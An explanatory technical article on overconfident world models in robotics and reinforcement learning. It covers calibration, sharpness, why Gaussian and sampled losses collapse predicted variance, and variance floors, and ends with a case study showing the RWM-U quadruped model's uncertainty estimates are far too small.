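# Overconfident world models and variance floors in autonomous systems

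## What is a world model, and when is it overconfident?

A world model predicts the next state of an environment from the current state and an action. It can be learned or built by hand. Robots, self-driving cars and game-playing programs use world models to predict the result of an action before taking it. Exact prediction is rarely possible, so many world models give a predictive distribution, which assigns a probability to each possible outcome. A mean and a variance often summarise this distribution. The mean is the best guess, and the variance measures how widely outcomes should scatter around it. The square root of the variance is the standard deviation.

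A world model is overconfident when the spread it predicts is smaller than its actual errors. Its best guesses may still be good, so this is easy to overlook. The fault becomes dangerous when a system relies on that spread to make decisions. *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* (2026) describes a robot that plans its path so that no obstacle touches its 90% prediction regions, which should contain the true future position 90% of the time. If the regions are too small, the robot can collide while following a plan that looked safe, and if they are too large, it may be too cautious to finish its task.

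### States, actions and rollouts

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the study of systems that learn to act through reward, and follows the standard terms in *Selective Dyna-Style Planning Under Limited Model Capacity* (Abbas, Sokota and colleagues, 2020). A state is the environment's situation at one moment, and an action is what the system does in it. The dynamics function, or transition distribution, gives the probability p(s′ | s, a) that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state.

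When a car follows another vehicle, the state is the positions and speeds of both, the action is how hard the car brakes or accelerates, and the transition distribution describes where the two vehicles may be a moment later. The car has no access to the true distribution, so it relies on a world model that approximates it.

*World Models*, a survey of the field by Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), lists three properties that distinguish a world model from other forecasting models: its predictions depend on the action, something downstream uses them to make decisions, and it can run on its own output. The third property allows the model to produce a rollout, in which it predicts the next state, treats that prediction as an observation, adds another action and predicts again. Twenty predictions of a tenth of a second each give the car an imagined future two seconds long. Only the first prediction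 starts from a measurement, so an early error carries over into all the later ones.

### Planning at each step, or training a policy inside the model

A planner is a procedure that uses predictions to choose actions. One common method, called model predictive control, makes a new plan at every step. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) uses this method in a system called PETS. PETS generates many candidate action sequences and runs a set of simulated particles through the model under each one. It averages the particles' rewards for each sequence, carries out only the first action of the best one, observes the new state and plans again.

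The Dreamer family of systems uses rollouts in advance, to train a policy. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) presents DreamerV3, in which one neural network picks actions and another estimates the value of the states they lead to. Both learn from imagined trajectories with a horizon of 16 steps. The system then acts directly from the policy, "without lookahead planning". *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) presents DreamerV3's successor, Dreamer 4, which improves its policy purely inside a model learned from recorded play. Dreamer 4 obtained diamonds in the video game Minecraft, a task of more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, without practising in the game itself.

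An overconfident model can do harm in both arrangements. A planner that replans at each step also gets a new measurement each time, so a wrong forecast of the vehicle ahead is soon replaced, although the next forecast comes from the same faulty model. A policy trained in the model absorbs the model's errors during training. DreamerV3 keeps collecting real experience while it trains, which gives the model a chance to improve. Dreamer 4 uses a fixed set of recordings, so no new experience can expose a mistake before the policy is deployed.

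### The Gaussian prediction and three sources of uncertainty

For continuous quantities such as position, the usual predictive distribution is the bell-shaped Gaussian:

p(s′ | s, a) = N( μ(s, a), σ²(s, a) )

Here μ is the predicted mean and σ² the predicted variance. Both depend on the state and the action, so the model can predict a small variance on an empty motorway and a large one at a junction. A simpler network outputs only the mean, and engineers train it to minimise its squared error. This is equivalent to fitting a Gaussian with the same variance everywhere, but Chua and colleagues point out that such a constant does not correspond to any notion of uncertainty. They treat such a network as putting all its probability on a single outcome. That is the extreme case of a degenerate distribution, a predictive distribution with nearly all its probability in one place.

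What should the variance account for? Abbas and colleagues separate several sources of uncertainty, of which three matter most for a world model.

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the environment itself. The driver ahead may or may not brake, and no number of recordings can determine which. Epistemic uncertainty comes from having too little data to identify the right model. For example, a few recordings from icy roads are not enough to determine how quickly vehicles stop on ice, but more recordings would reduce the uncertainty. Model inadequacy is the error that remains because no model of the chosen kind can match the environment. If a car's model treats every vehicle's speed as constant, it will mispredict braking however many recordings it is trained on, and only a richer model will reduce the error.

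The variance that a Gaussian network learns is meant to capture aleatoric uncertainty and does not capture epistemic uncertainty. Chua and colleagues warn that it takes arbitrary values on inputs unlike the training data. They address this with an ensemble of models trained for the same task, each on its own random resample of the data. The models tend to disagree more where data are scarce, so their disagreement is a sign of epistemic uncertainty.

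However, the members of an ensemble can agree and still be wrong. Abbas and colleagues trained networks of three sizes on 5,000 points from the curve y = x + sin(4x) + sin(13x). An ensemble of large networks fitted the curve, and its members disagreed outside the range of the training data, as they should. The smaller networks could not fit the waves, and their disagreement did not reflect their errors, even where data were abundant. A learned variance did reflect those errors, because a network can reduce its loss by predicting a higher variance where it fits badly. A variance meant to capture randomness in the data can therefore also capture some of the model's own error.

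### Calibration and coverage

A world model is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. The simplest check is coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside a stated interval. If a Gaussian prediction is calibrated, 68% of outcomes lie within one stated standard deviation of the mean and 95% within two. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) uses these standard benchmarks to test a walking robot's world model.

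Suppose now that the car predicts the position of the vehicle ahead at the next time step and states a standard deviation of 0.1 m. Its errors are Gaussian and average zero, but their standard deviation is really 0.3 m. An interval of one stated standard deviation then reaches only a third of a true one. With Φ for the cumulative distribution of the standard Gaussian, the coverage is

2Φ(0.1/0.3) − 1 ≈ 2(0.631) − 1 ≈ 26%

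and for two stated standard deviations it is

2Φ(0.2/0.3) − 1 ≈ 2(0.748) − 1 ≈ 50%.

| Distance from the predicted position | Coverage if calibrated | Coverage for this car |
|---|---|---|
| within 0.1 m (one stated standard deviation) | 68% | 26% |
| within 0.2 m (two) | 95% | 50% |
| within 0.3 m (three) | 99.7% | 68% |

The last row matters most for safety. The model assigns a probability of about 1 in 370 to the vehicle ahead being more than 0.3 m from its predicted position, but this happens in about 1 in 3 predictions.

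Singh also reports the average absolute error divided by the average stated standard deviation. A calibrated Gaussian scores 0.80 rather than 1 because its average absolute error is smaller than its standard deviation. The car scores about 2.4, so by both measures its stated standard deviation is about three times too small.

Coverage is an average, so it can hide overconfidence in particular situations. If a car's one-standard-deviation intervals cover 90% of outcomes on motorways and 46% in towns, and it spends half its time in each, its overall coverage is the ideal 68%, but it is overconfident in towns, where pedestrians are. The mix of situations can also change after the test. *Calibrated for Which Policy?* (2026) makes this point about world models. Engineers usually check calibration on data that one policy collected, and then a planner chooses the actions. The laws of motion don't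 change, but the planner steers towards other states and actions, where the model's errors may follow a different pattern. A claim that a world model is calibrated is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the situations tested.

### Why calibration is not enough

A forecaster can be calibrated but nearly useless. Someone who forecasts the long-run frequency of rain every morning will be right about the frequency, but the forecast won't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella today. It lacks sharpness, which is the narrowness of a predictive distribution.

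*Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) makes the contrast precise with a simulated weather service. On each of 10,000 occasions, the current state of the atmosphere, μ, is drawn from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and the weather that follows is drawn from a Gaussian with mean μ and variance 1. An ideal forecaster knows μ and issues the second distribution as the forecast. A "climatological" forecaster ignores μ and always issues the long-run distribution, which has mean 0 and variance 2. Both pass the usual calibration check, which tests whether outcomes fall in each part of the forecast distribution as often as they should. Yet the climatological forecaster's intervals are about 1.4 times as wide and are the same on every occasion.

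Their rule, which forecasters still follow, is to make predictive distributions as sharp as possible subject to calibration. Calibration comes first because sharpness depends only on the forecasts, so a model can increase it by stating smaller variances even if it has learned nothing. Calibration also depends on the outcomes. The car that states 0.1 m is sharper than a calibrated car that states 0.3 m, but its smaller spread adds no information about where the vehicle ahead will be. If a car stated a spread of 5 m, the vehicle ahead would nearly always fall inside its intervals, but the forecasts would be little help in deciding when to brake.

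A single score can reward both calibration and sharpness. Statisticians call a score proper if a forecaster gets the best average score by issuing the true distribution. One example is the negative log-likelihood, the negative logarithm of the probability density that the model gave to what happened. It is also a common training loss for world models. However, *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) checks calibration separately, because a model may improve its score by becoming sharper but less well calibrated.

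A variance floor is a lower limit on the variance that a model may predict. For example, a floor of 0.09 m² would keep the car's stated standard deviation from falling below 0.3 m. This might help because the planner would then assign a miss of more than 0.3 m its actual probability of one in three, but it would not improve the model's best guesses.

### Which world models state a variance?

This kind of floor can only be applied to a model that outputs a variance, and many world models in use in 2026 do not.

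Gaussian ensembles predict a variance as well as a mean. Each of the five networks in PETS outputs both for every component of the state. The robot model that Singh tested also has five predictors, each with its own mean and standard deviation.

Recurrent latent models carry a compressed summary of the past from step to step and predict how it will change. In the design that Zidan and colleagues trace from PlaNet to the Dreamer line, part of the summary is computed deterministically from the past, and part is drawn at random from a Gaussian with a learned mean and variance. That variance describes an internal code rather than a position in metres, so it cannot be compared directly with a measured error. DreamerV2 replaced the Gaussian with probabilities over discrete codes, and DreamerV3 kept them. Such a model can still be overconfident by giving one code nearly all the probability, but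 any lower limit has to apply to the probabilities rather than to a variance.

Video generators, such as NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 models (2026) and World Labs' *Atlas* (2026), produce the next images of a scene. The dynamics model in Dreamer 4 works similarly, refining random noise in four passes into a compressed version of the next frame. The result is one sample of what might happen, with no variance. An engineer could generate many samples and measure how far they scatter, but this takes many times the computation. Mei, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *World Models That Know When They Don't Know*, instead add a small network to the generator. For each patch of the video, it estimates confidence as the probability that the error is below a chosen threshold, rather than as a variance.

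Joint-embedding models predict an embedding, a list of numbers that encodes the next observation, rather than its pixels. Most learn by minimising squared error and output a single point. *VJEPA* (Huang, 2026) shows that training with squared error is equivalent to assuming a Gaussian with a fixed variance, and proposes a version that learns the variance. But a single Gaussian has only one centre. If the vehicle ahead will either carry straight on or turn off, that centre may lie between the two paths, where the vehicle will almost certainly not be. *MDN-VJEPA* (2026) therefore predicts several distinct futures, each with its own probability and region of uncertainty.

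## Why does training push a learned model's variance towards zero?

A Gaussian world model usually learns its mean and variance from one loss, the negative log-likelihood. This loss is a proper score, so on new outcomes it is lowest on average when the model predicts the true spread. But training scores the model on the same outcomes it uses to fit the mean, which can drive the predicted variance far below the true one. Even without this reuse of data, the variance can be too low in situations missing from the data, where training doesn't determine it, or because the model was trained with a loss that is lowest when the variance is zero.

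### A loss with no lower limit

Suppose a model predicts a mean μ and a variance σ² for a quantity that turns out to be y. The error r = y − μ is the residual. Leaving out a constant, the negative log-likelihood is

L = ½ log σ² + r² / (2σ²)

The second term penalises errors that are large compared with the stated spread. On its own it would favour an enormous variance, so the first term penalises the spread itself. Training changes the mean and the variance in whichever direction lowers the loss, and the gradients give that direction:

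∂L/∂μ = (μ − y) / σ²

∂L/∂σ² = (σ² − r²) / (2σ⁴)

If the stated variance exceeds the squared residual, the second gradient is positive and training lowers the variance. If the stated variance is smaller, training raises it. For a fixed residual the best variance is therefore exactly r², and the loss at that point is

L = log |r| + ½

| Residual | Best standard deviation | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | −1.80 |
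| 0.01 | 0.01 | −4.11 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | −6.41 |

Every tenfold cut in the residual lowers the loss by another 2.3, and the loss has no lower limit. This is possible because the loss uses a probability density, which, unlike a probability, can exceed one. For example, a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 mm has a density of about 400 per metre at its centre.

The same loss penalizes overconfidence heavily, but only on outcomes that were not used to fit the mean. If a model predicts a standard deviation of 0.001 for such an outcome and its error is 0.1, the squared-error term alone is 5,000.

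### How memorised noise disappears from the variance

Suppose that the position of the vehicle ahead varies with a standard deviation of 0.3 m, because drivers in the same situation behave differently. A large network can learn where the vehicle ended up in each recorded situation, including the part due to chance. The residuals then approach zero, and the gradient of the loss with respect to the variance approaches 1/(2σ²). This is always positive, so training keeps reducing the variance. Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, call this variance overfitting and point out that the gradient grows as the variance shrinks. If the network outputs the logarithm of the variance, the gradient with respect to that output approaches a constant ½ instead, which still keeps reducing the variance.

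The drivers are as unpredictable as before. When the same situation comes up again, the model's error has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.3 ≈ 0.42 m, rather than 0.3 m, because the prediction contains one random deviation and the new outcome contains another. The model's predicted standard deviation is almost zero.

Overconfidence starts well before the fit is exact. Regier (2026), in *Cross-Fitting for Neural Posterior Estimation*, adapts a standard statistical result to show how much the training residuals understate the error on a fresh outcome y′ in the same situation:

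E[(y′ − μ)²] − E[(y − μ)²] = 2 Cov(y, μ)

The covariance on the right measures how much the prediction moves with the particular outcome used to fit it. For example, if the prediction is the average of n recorded outcomes from one situation, each with variance v, the covariance is v/n.

| Outcomes averaged | Mean squared error in training | Mean squared error on new outcomes | Standard deviation too small by a factor of |
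|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2v | no limit |
| 2 | 0.50v | 1.50v | 1.7 |
| 4 | 0.75v | 1.25v | 1.3 |
| 20 | 0.95v | 1.05v | 1.05 |

The same principle applies to a neural network, although it does not average recordings in this way. The more freely the predicted mean can fit individual outcomes, the less useful the training residuals are for estimating future errors.

Engineers commonly guard against overfitting with early stopping, which means keeping the version of the network with the lowest loss on separate validation data. Regier tested how well this works for networks that infer the unknown inputs of a simulation from its output. In one run with 200 unknowns and 10,000 simulated examples, the mean predictions kept improving for 337 passes through the data, while calibration got steadily worse. Early stopping kept the version from pass 278, when the mean predictions had not yet reached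 their best and the variance was already too small.

Regier measures calibration as the average squared error divided by the predicted variance, which should be 1. Across three test problems and two types of model, ordinary training with early stopping gave values from 0.82 to 1.51. At 1.51, the predicted standard deviation is about a fifth too small. Early stopping prevented the variance from collapsing completely, but it could still be too large or too small.

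The problem does not arise if a simulator is fast enough to supply new examples at every training step, because the network never sees an outcome twice. A robot that learns from a fixed set of recordings has to train on the same outcomes repeatedly.

### The same fault in Gaussian mixtures

Statisticians knew of this weakness long before neural networks were common. Kiefer and Wolfowitz showed in 1956 that the likelihood of a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of several Gaussians, can grow without limit. This happens when one Gaussian is centred on a single data point and its variance shrinks to zero, so the density at that point grows without limit. A second, wider Gaussian covers the other points and keeps their densities above zero. *A data driven equivariant approach to constrained Gaussian mixture modeling* (2016) explains that when the usual fitting procedure, the expectation–maximisation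 algorithm, gets near such a solution, it moves towards it and the likelihood diverges extremely fast.

A single Gaussian fitted to many different values can't shrink to zero variance, because it has to cover all of them. A world model, however, predicts a separate mean and variance for every input, so training can shrink a separate Gaussian onto each training point. As Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues (2025) explain in *On the Effect of Regularization on Nonparametric Mean-Variance Regression*, one point is enough. Once the residual there reaches zero, nothing limits how small the variance at that point can become.

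The usual countermeasure is regularisation, a penalty on complicated functions. Wong-Toi and colleagues analysed an idealised model flexible enough to represent any smooth function, and found that the mean and the variance both need a penalty. With a penalty on the variance alone, the mean can still fit every data point, and the variance can shrink everywhere at once. Penalising only the mean still leaves it crossing some of the data, and the variance can collapse at those crossings.

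The right strength for the penalties is hard to choose. If regularisation is too weak, the model fits the data perfectly and predicts no noise. If the mean is regularised too strongly, the model predicts a nearly constant value and treats all the variation as noise. The change from one to the other can be abrupt, the useful range between them is fairly narrow, and repeated runs with the same settings can differ considerably.

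Models that draw part of their prediction from a hidden random code have the same flaw. Mattei and Frellsen (2018), in *Leveraging the Exact Likelihood of Deep Latent Variable Models*, proved that the likelihood of such models is unbounded when their outputs are Gaussian, even if the network has a single hidden unit. The infinite-likelihood solutions they constructed are useless because each one describes all the data as a symmetrical cloud around one training example. A lower limit on the variance makes the likelihood bounded.

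They also proved that models of yes-or-no data do not have this problem, because no probability can exceed one. The same reasoning applies to world models with discrete codes, such as DreamerV3, because their loss for predicting a code cannot fall below zero. But this loss reaches zero when the model gives the observed code all the probability, so a bounded loss can still favour a degenerate distribution on memorised data.

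### What changes when the variance is fitted on held-out data

Jordahn and colleagues doubt that restraining the mean is the right remedy, because tuning the penalties is often impractical for large models and very large networks can keep improving on new data after they have fitted their training data exactly. They propose letting the mean fit as well as it can and learning the variance from data that was not used to fit the mean. Nix and Weigend made a similar proposal for small networks in 1994.

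Their experiments cover thirteen prediction tasks. Ten are properties of small molecules, with 110,000 molecules for training, 10,000 held out and 10,381 for testing. The others are a person's age from a photograph, house prices in California and the release year of a song. The comparison networks learned a mean and a variance together, using the ordinary Gaussian loss or one of three modified versions. All of them trained until their mean predictions were at their best on the held-out data, whatever the variance was doing. Jordahn and colleagues then multiplied all of a network's variances by one constant, chosen on the held-out data, and compared the loss on test data before and after. The results for the ordinary loss include:

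| Task | Test loss before rescaling | Test loss after rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Energy of a molecule's highest occupied orbital | 281 | −1.94 |
| Energy of its lowest unoccupied orbital | 212 | −2.28 |
| Age from a photograph | 27.4 | 3.37 |
| Release year of a song | 3.43 | 3.38 |

We can estimate from these gaps how far the variances had collapsed. If every predicted standard deviation is too small by a factor k, correcting it lowers the loss by (k² − 1)/2 − log k. The predicted standard deviations were therefore about 24 and 21 times too small for the two energies, and about 7 times too small for age. These factors are rough because the loss before rescaling varied widely between runs, particularly for the first energy.

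The song model's variance barely collapsed. Jordahn and colleagues suggest that its mean stopped improving so early that training ended before the network could fit its data exactly. This supports their explanation and shows that training with a Gaussian loss does not always cause collapse.

Rescaling the collapsed variances by a single constant corrected most of the error because the network often still predicted higher variances for harder cases, although the values were far too small. A more flexible correction, which could rescale large and small variances by different amounts, was not significantly better.

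Jordahn and colleagues' own method uses separate data to fit the mean and the variance. They train an ordinary network on squared error, freeze it, and then use held-out data to fit linear functions of its internal layers that predict the variance. The final prediction averages the distributions from these layers. The test loss was −1.96 and −2.30 for the two energies, slightly better than the rescaled networks, and 3.25 for age. The method also beat the rescaled networks on one of the other molecular properties with as few as 200 held-out molecules, about 0.2% of the training set. One of the modified losses did clearly better on house prices, though.

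Regier's formula explains why held-out data help. If an outcome had no influence on the mean, the covariance is zero, and the residual is on average as large as a future error. To avoid setting data aside permanently, Regier used cross-fitting, which divides the data into ten parts and trains ten mean networks, each on nine of them. Each network predicts the part it was not trained on, and another network learns the spread from the residuals. When Regier used residuals from the training parts instead, the ratio of squared error to predicted variance rose from about 0.99 to 1.15, although the mean predictions were identical.

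The average squared residual is the true variance plus the squared error of the predicted mean, so a variance learned this way also includes some of the model's error. This is useful for planning, which must account for how far off the prediction may be, whatever the reason.

Both papers examine the loss that PETS and similar systems apply to recorded transitions, though neither trains a world model. Engineers normally train these systems on the same recordings many times.

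### A different fault: variances that are too large

*On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2022) reports nearly the opposite problem with the Gaussian loss, in networks whose mean predictions stayed poor and whose variances grew to cover the errors.

The cause is the first gradient, (μ − y)/σ², which divides the error by the variance. Early in training, a network fits some regions better than others and predicts a larger variance where it fits badly. If the variance matches the squared error, the size of the gradient is about one divided by the error. A point with an error of 0.3 then has a gradient about 30 times smaller than a point with an error of 0.01, whereas under squared error its gradient would be 30 times larger. The badly fitted regions get little correction, so they stay badly fitted and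 keep their large variances.

Seitzer and colleagues demonstrated this on a slightly noisy sine wave. A network trained with squared error found the best fit within 100,000 updates, but one trained with the Gaussian loss had still not found it after 10 million. Their second example, predicting the motion of sliding objects, is closer to what a world model does. The network gave some of the data a high variance and effectively ignored them, and these were the most important cases, in which objects interacted.

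Their remedy, called β-NLL, multiplies each point's loss by σ^(2β) and treats that factor as a fixed weight. A β of 0 gives the ordinary loss, and a β of 1 gives the mean the same gradient as squared error. They found that 0.5 generally worked best.

β-NLL does not eliminate variance overfitting. In Jordahn and colleagues' experiments, it reduced the test loss before rescaling from 281 to 62 for the first orbital energy and from 27.4 to 12.1 for age, but the reduced losses are still far worse than those after rescaling. Regier also found that β-NLL changed little.

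Jordahn and colleagues also report that they generally did not see the optimisation problem. Their networks predicted the mean about as accurately with the ordinary Gaussian loss as with squared error. They suspect that other researchers stopped training when the validation loss was lowest, which can happen before the network has finished learning the mean. Regier's run fits that suspicion, since early stopping selected pass 278 although the mean improved until pass 337. But early stopping cannot explain the sine wave, where the poor fit persisted through 10 million updates. The optimisation problem therefore seems to be real but to depend on the task.

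The two faults need different tests. Variance overfitting produces a good mean with a variance that is far too small, which shows up on held-out data. The optimisation problem produces a poor mean with a large variance. That variance may accurately reflect the model's error, but it hides the fact that the model could have learned more.

### Where there are no data, nothing fixes the variance

Held-out data usually come from the same situations as the training data, so they help little in the unfamiliar states that a planner may steer towards.

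The variance is arbitrary in states outside the training data because the loss only has terms for recorded transitions. When Chua and colleagues built PETS, the variance occasionally collapsed to zero or exploded towards infinity, so they bounded it.

The way networks produce a variance makes such extremes more likely. A variance must be positive, so many networks output its logarithm and then exponentiate it. If the raw output drifts down by 4.6 as the state moves away from the data, the variance falls by a factor of 100 and the standard deviation by a factor of 10. An equal drift upwards makes the standard deviation ten times too large. Chua and colleagues contrast this with Gaussian processes, an older kind of model that predicts from similarity to known examples and has a variance that is bounded and changes smoothly.

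A Gaussian model's variance can stay close to zero even when its mean changes smoothly. Jordahn and colleagues compare the Gaussian model with a two-class classifier. If the classifier's output changes gradually from one class to the other, it has to pass through probabilities near 50%, which represent uncertainty. A Gaussian model outputs its mean and variance separately, so the mean can move gradually from one value to another without the variance rising.

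### Losses that are lowest at zero variance

With unlimited fresh data, training on the negative log-likelihood would no longer favor understating the variance, but training on some other losses still would.

One of these is squared error on a sampled prediction. Rather than comparing the outcome with the predicted mean, the training procedure draws one random sample from the predictive distribution and compares the outcome with that. It may look like a natural way to train a model that will later produce rollouts by sampling. The sample can be written as μ + σε, where ε is a random number with mean 0 and variance 1. For a target y, the squared error is

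(μ + σε − y)² = (μ − y)² + 2(μ − y)σε + σ²ε²

Averaged over ε, the middle term vanishes and ε² becomes 1, so the expected loss is

E[(μ + σε − y)²] = (μ − y)² + σ²

The variance now appears only as a cost. Whatever the target, the loss is smallest at σ = 0.

Even when the environment is random, the model does best with a variance of zero. If the target has mean m and variance v, the expected loss is (μ − m)² + v + σ², and the model can't change v. Suppose the position of the vehicle ahead has a true standard deviation of 0.3 m and the model predicts the mean exactly. If the model correctly states a standard deviation of 0.3 m, its expected loss is 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18. If it states zero instead, its loss halves to 0.09. Engineers have trained at least one real robot's world model with a sampled loss of this kind.

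The same effect appears in losses based on values rather than states. The value of a state is the total reward a system can expect from that state onward. A value-aware loss penalizes a model when the states it predicts have the wrong value, so the model does not need to use its capacity on details that do not affect reward. MuZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned to play Go, chess and video games, uses a loss of this kind.

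Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, examined what happens when such a loss draws samples from a model with random predictions. For a loss that compares the value of one predicted state with the value of the state that followed, they showed that

sampled loss = intended loss + Var[V(ŝ)]

Here V(ŝ) is the value of the sampled state ŝ. The extra term penalises the model whenever its possible futures differ in value. They proved that minimising the sampled loss can therefore select a model with too little variance, even when the data cover every state and action adequately. The variance that is lost is variance in value, so the model could still spread its predictions over equally good futures. This is bad for planning, because distinguishing between futures matters most when one is much worse than another.

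Voelcker and colleagues correct this fault by drawing at least two samples from the model for each recorded transition, estimating the variance of the samples' values and subtracting it from the loss. This is possible because the model can generate as many samples as needed, although the environment supplies only one outcome per recorded transition. They tested the correction on 1,000 small, randomly generated decision problems. It didn't help when the environment was nearly deterministic, but as randomness increased, the corrected loss gave the most accurate values. In harder tests with simulated bodies, it clearly improved a MuZero-style system on humanoid tasks and made less difference on tasks with a simulated dog.

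MuZero largely avoids the problem because its model is deterministic and has no variance to lose. Voelcker and colleagues also proved that, under fairly general conditions, a deterministic model can correctly predict the expected value of the next state even in a random environment. That expected value may be enough to compare actions by their average reward, but it isn't enough to judge how bad the outcome might be.

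## How far off can a real robot model's stated uncertainty be?

The published code for RWM-U, a world model for the four-legged robot ANYmal D, uses the sampled loss that is lowest at zero variance. Singh rebuilt the model and compared its stated uncertainty with its actual errors. Over rollouts of 100 steps, the length used to train policies, intervals that should have contained 68% of outcomes contained fewer than 5%.

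### Five heads on one trunk

RWM-U extends RWM, a model that *Robotic World Model* (2025) introduced and tested on ANYmal D and a humanoid robot, the Unitree G1. RWM describes the robot with 45 numbers, which cover its velocity, its tilt, and the angle, speed and torque of each joint. It takes the last 32 states and joint commands and predicts the state a fiftieth of a second later, so a rollout of 100 steps lasts two seconds.

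RWM gave no usable estimate of its uncertainty, so it needed fresh experience to correct its errors. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (Li, Krause and Hutter, 2025) added an estimate so that a policy could learn from a fixed set of recordings. Its model has a recurrent network, called the trunk, that summarises the history, and five small output networks, called heads, that take the summary as input.

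As in PETS, each head predicts a mean and a variance. The variance should capture aleatoric uncertainty, and the disagreement between the five means should capture epistemic uncertainty. The disagreement u then reduces the reward r that the policy receives in imagination:

r̃ = r − λu

The weight λ sets the strength of the penalty. Li and colleagues got overconfident, unreliable policies when it was too small, and a robot that often stood still when it was too large. They settled on a weight of 1 and ran penalty-trained policies on both real robots.

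They also make three claims that Singh could test: that the learned variance "captures aleatoric uncertainty effectively", that the disagreement closely follows the trend of the prediction error, and that uncertainty is "effectively propagated over long horizons".

The heads' own variance never reaches the policy. Singh found that the released code computes this variance but doesn't use it, and RWM-U's first author confirmed that it is only for analysis. The first author also confirmed that the penalty should use the standard deviation across the heads, as the code does, although the paper's equation uses a variance.

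### How large the shortfall was

The RWM-U team released its code, one trained model and one data file. The file contains ten 20-second episodes of simulated trotting on flat ground, and the robot never falls. Singh took two separate stretches from each episode, which gave 20 independent tests. In each test, the model reads 32 steps and predicts the next 368. Singh had rebuilt the model and checked that its outputs, losses and gradients matched those of the released code exactly, so copying mistakes could not explain the results.

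These are the results for the released model. Each row averages over all the steps up to that horizon.

| Steps predicted | Error ÷ a head's own standard deviation | Error ÷ disagreement | Coverage within one unit of disagreement | Coverage within two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,827 | 8.3 | 16.2% | 30.1% |
| 8 | 3,034 | 15.1 | 10.0% | 19.8% |
| 32 | 4,525 | 22.6 | 7.0% | 13.7% |
| 100 | 11,683 | 33.4 | 4.6% | 9.3% |
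| 368 | 20,669 | 34.4 | 3.6% | 7.2% |
| Calibrated Gaussian, any horizon | 0.80 | 0.80 | 68% | 95% |

At one step, the disagreement was 8.3 times smaller than the error, and the heads' standard deviation was 1,827 times smaller than the error. At the second ratio, a model that typically missed a joint angle by one degree would output a standard deviation of about 0.0005 degrees. The disagreement was too small for all 45 predicted quantities, not just a few badly predicted ones.

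### Was the robot simply predictable?

Li and colleagues took the heads' low variance as a sign that the robot's motion has little randomness. The recordings can't show whether this is right, because the simulated robot may well be nearly deterministic. Singh therefore trained the same kind of output head on artificial data with known noise, whose standard deviation varied 25-fold across the inputs.

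With the sampled loss, the predicted standard deviation ended up 22 times smaller than the true noise and almost the same for every input. With the negative log-likelihood, which the released code includes as an unused option, the typical prediction was 0.98 of the true value, but predictions still varied by at most a factor of 3.7 across the inputs. The sampled loss can therefore cause the collapse by itself, even when the data are very noisy.

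RWM-U has a lower limit on the standard deviation, but the limit is a trained parameter and can fall. The design comes from PETS, in which one term of the loss pushes the lower limit up and the upper limit down. RWM-U's code instead defines the upper limit as the lower limit plus a gap, so that term only narrows the gap. Nothing keeps the lower limit from falling, and in Singh's training runs it fell along with the variance. Programs with the PETS design seem rarely to train it on a sampled loss. Of ten such public programs that Singh found, only one could do this, and only as an option.

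The loss may not explain the full factor of 1,827. Singh calculated that the released code would need at least 45,737 training iterations to lower the variance limits to their values in the released model, which is labeled 5,000 iterations. The first author attributes this mismatch to the published code being several revisions removed from the setup that trained the model.

### Why the heads agree on wrong predictions

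The sampled loss doesn't explain why the disagreement is too small, because disagreement depends only on the heads' means. When Singh trained separate models with the negative log-likelihood instead, their disagreement was no better calibrated.

One possible cause is model inadequacy. Abbas and colleagues showed with small networks that models that share a limitation can agree on a wrong answer. The shared trunk makes this more likely. Each ensemble member consists of the trunk and its own head, and the trunk holds 89% of the member's parameters. If the trunk's summary leaves out an early sign that a foot is slipping, no head can recover it, and all five will make a similar error.

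To measure the effect of the shared trunk, Singh trained five complete models separately and used them as an ensemble. On two episodes that the models had not seen, their error over 100 steps was 5.2 times their disagreement, compared with 10.5 times for Singh's ensembles with a shared trunk. About 70% of the improvement came from greater disagreement and the rest from more accurate predictions. The separate models also had 3.5 times as many parameters, so removing the shared trunk may explain only part of the twofold improvement. Coverage rose from 8.2% to 15.3%, but the separate models were still far too confident.

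The other cause is how the released evaluation code produces a rollout. After every step, it averages the five heads' predictions and uses that average as the next state for all of them. Suppose the heads predict forward speeds between 0.48 and 0.52 m/s when the true speed is 0.60 m/s. All five continue from 0.50 m/s, which removes their small differences but keeps their shared error of 0.10 m/s. By step 100, the error has built up over 100 predictions, while the disagreement still reflects only one prediction from a common starting point. In four of the test stretches, the released model's average error was 13 times larger over 368 steps than over the first step, but its disagreement was only 1.6 times larger.

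When Singh let each head continue from its own predictions, coverage over 100 steps rose from 4.6% to 33%, and the gap between disagreement and error shrank by about three-quarters on a logarithmic scale. The claim that uncertainty is "effectively propagated" is therefore false for the released evaluation code. Singh did not test the rollouts that the released code uses to train policies, in which each imagined robot follows a single head rather than the average.

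### Ranking errors and sizing them

The disagreement was much better at showing which predictions were worse. Singh measured this with the Spearman correlation, which compares two orderings and equals 1 when they are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. Over 100 steps, the correlation between disagreement and error was 0.90.

The disagreement ranked errors better than a simple count of steps at every horizon from 8 steps on. This comparison matters because errors grow during a rollout, so anything else that grows will appear to predict them, and a high correlation alone could be trivial. In a test on 70 shorter stretches, the disagreement also did better than another readily available signal, the size of the movement that the model predicts at each step. The 20 full-length stretches were too few to settle the comparison with movement size.

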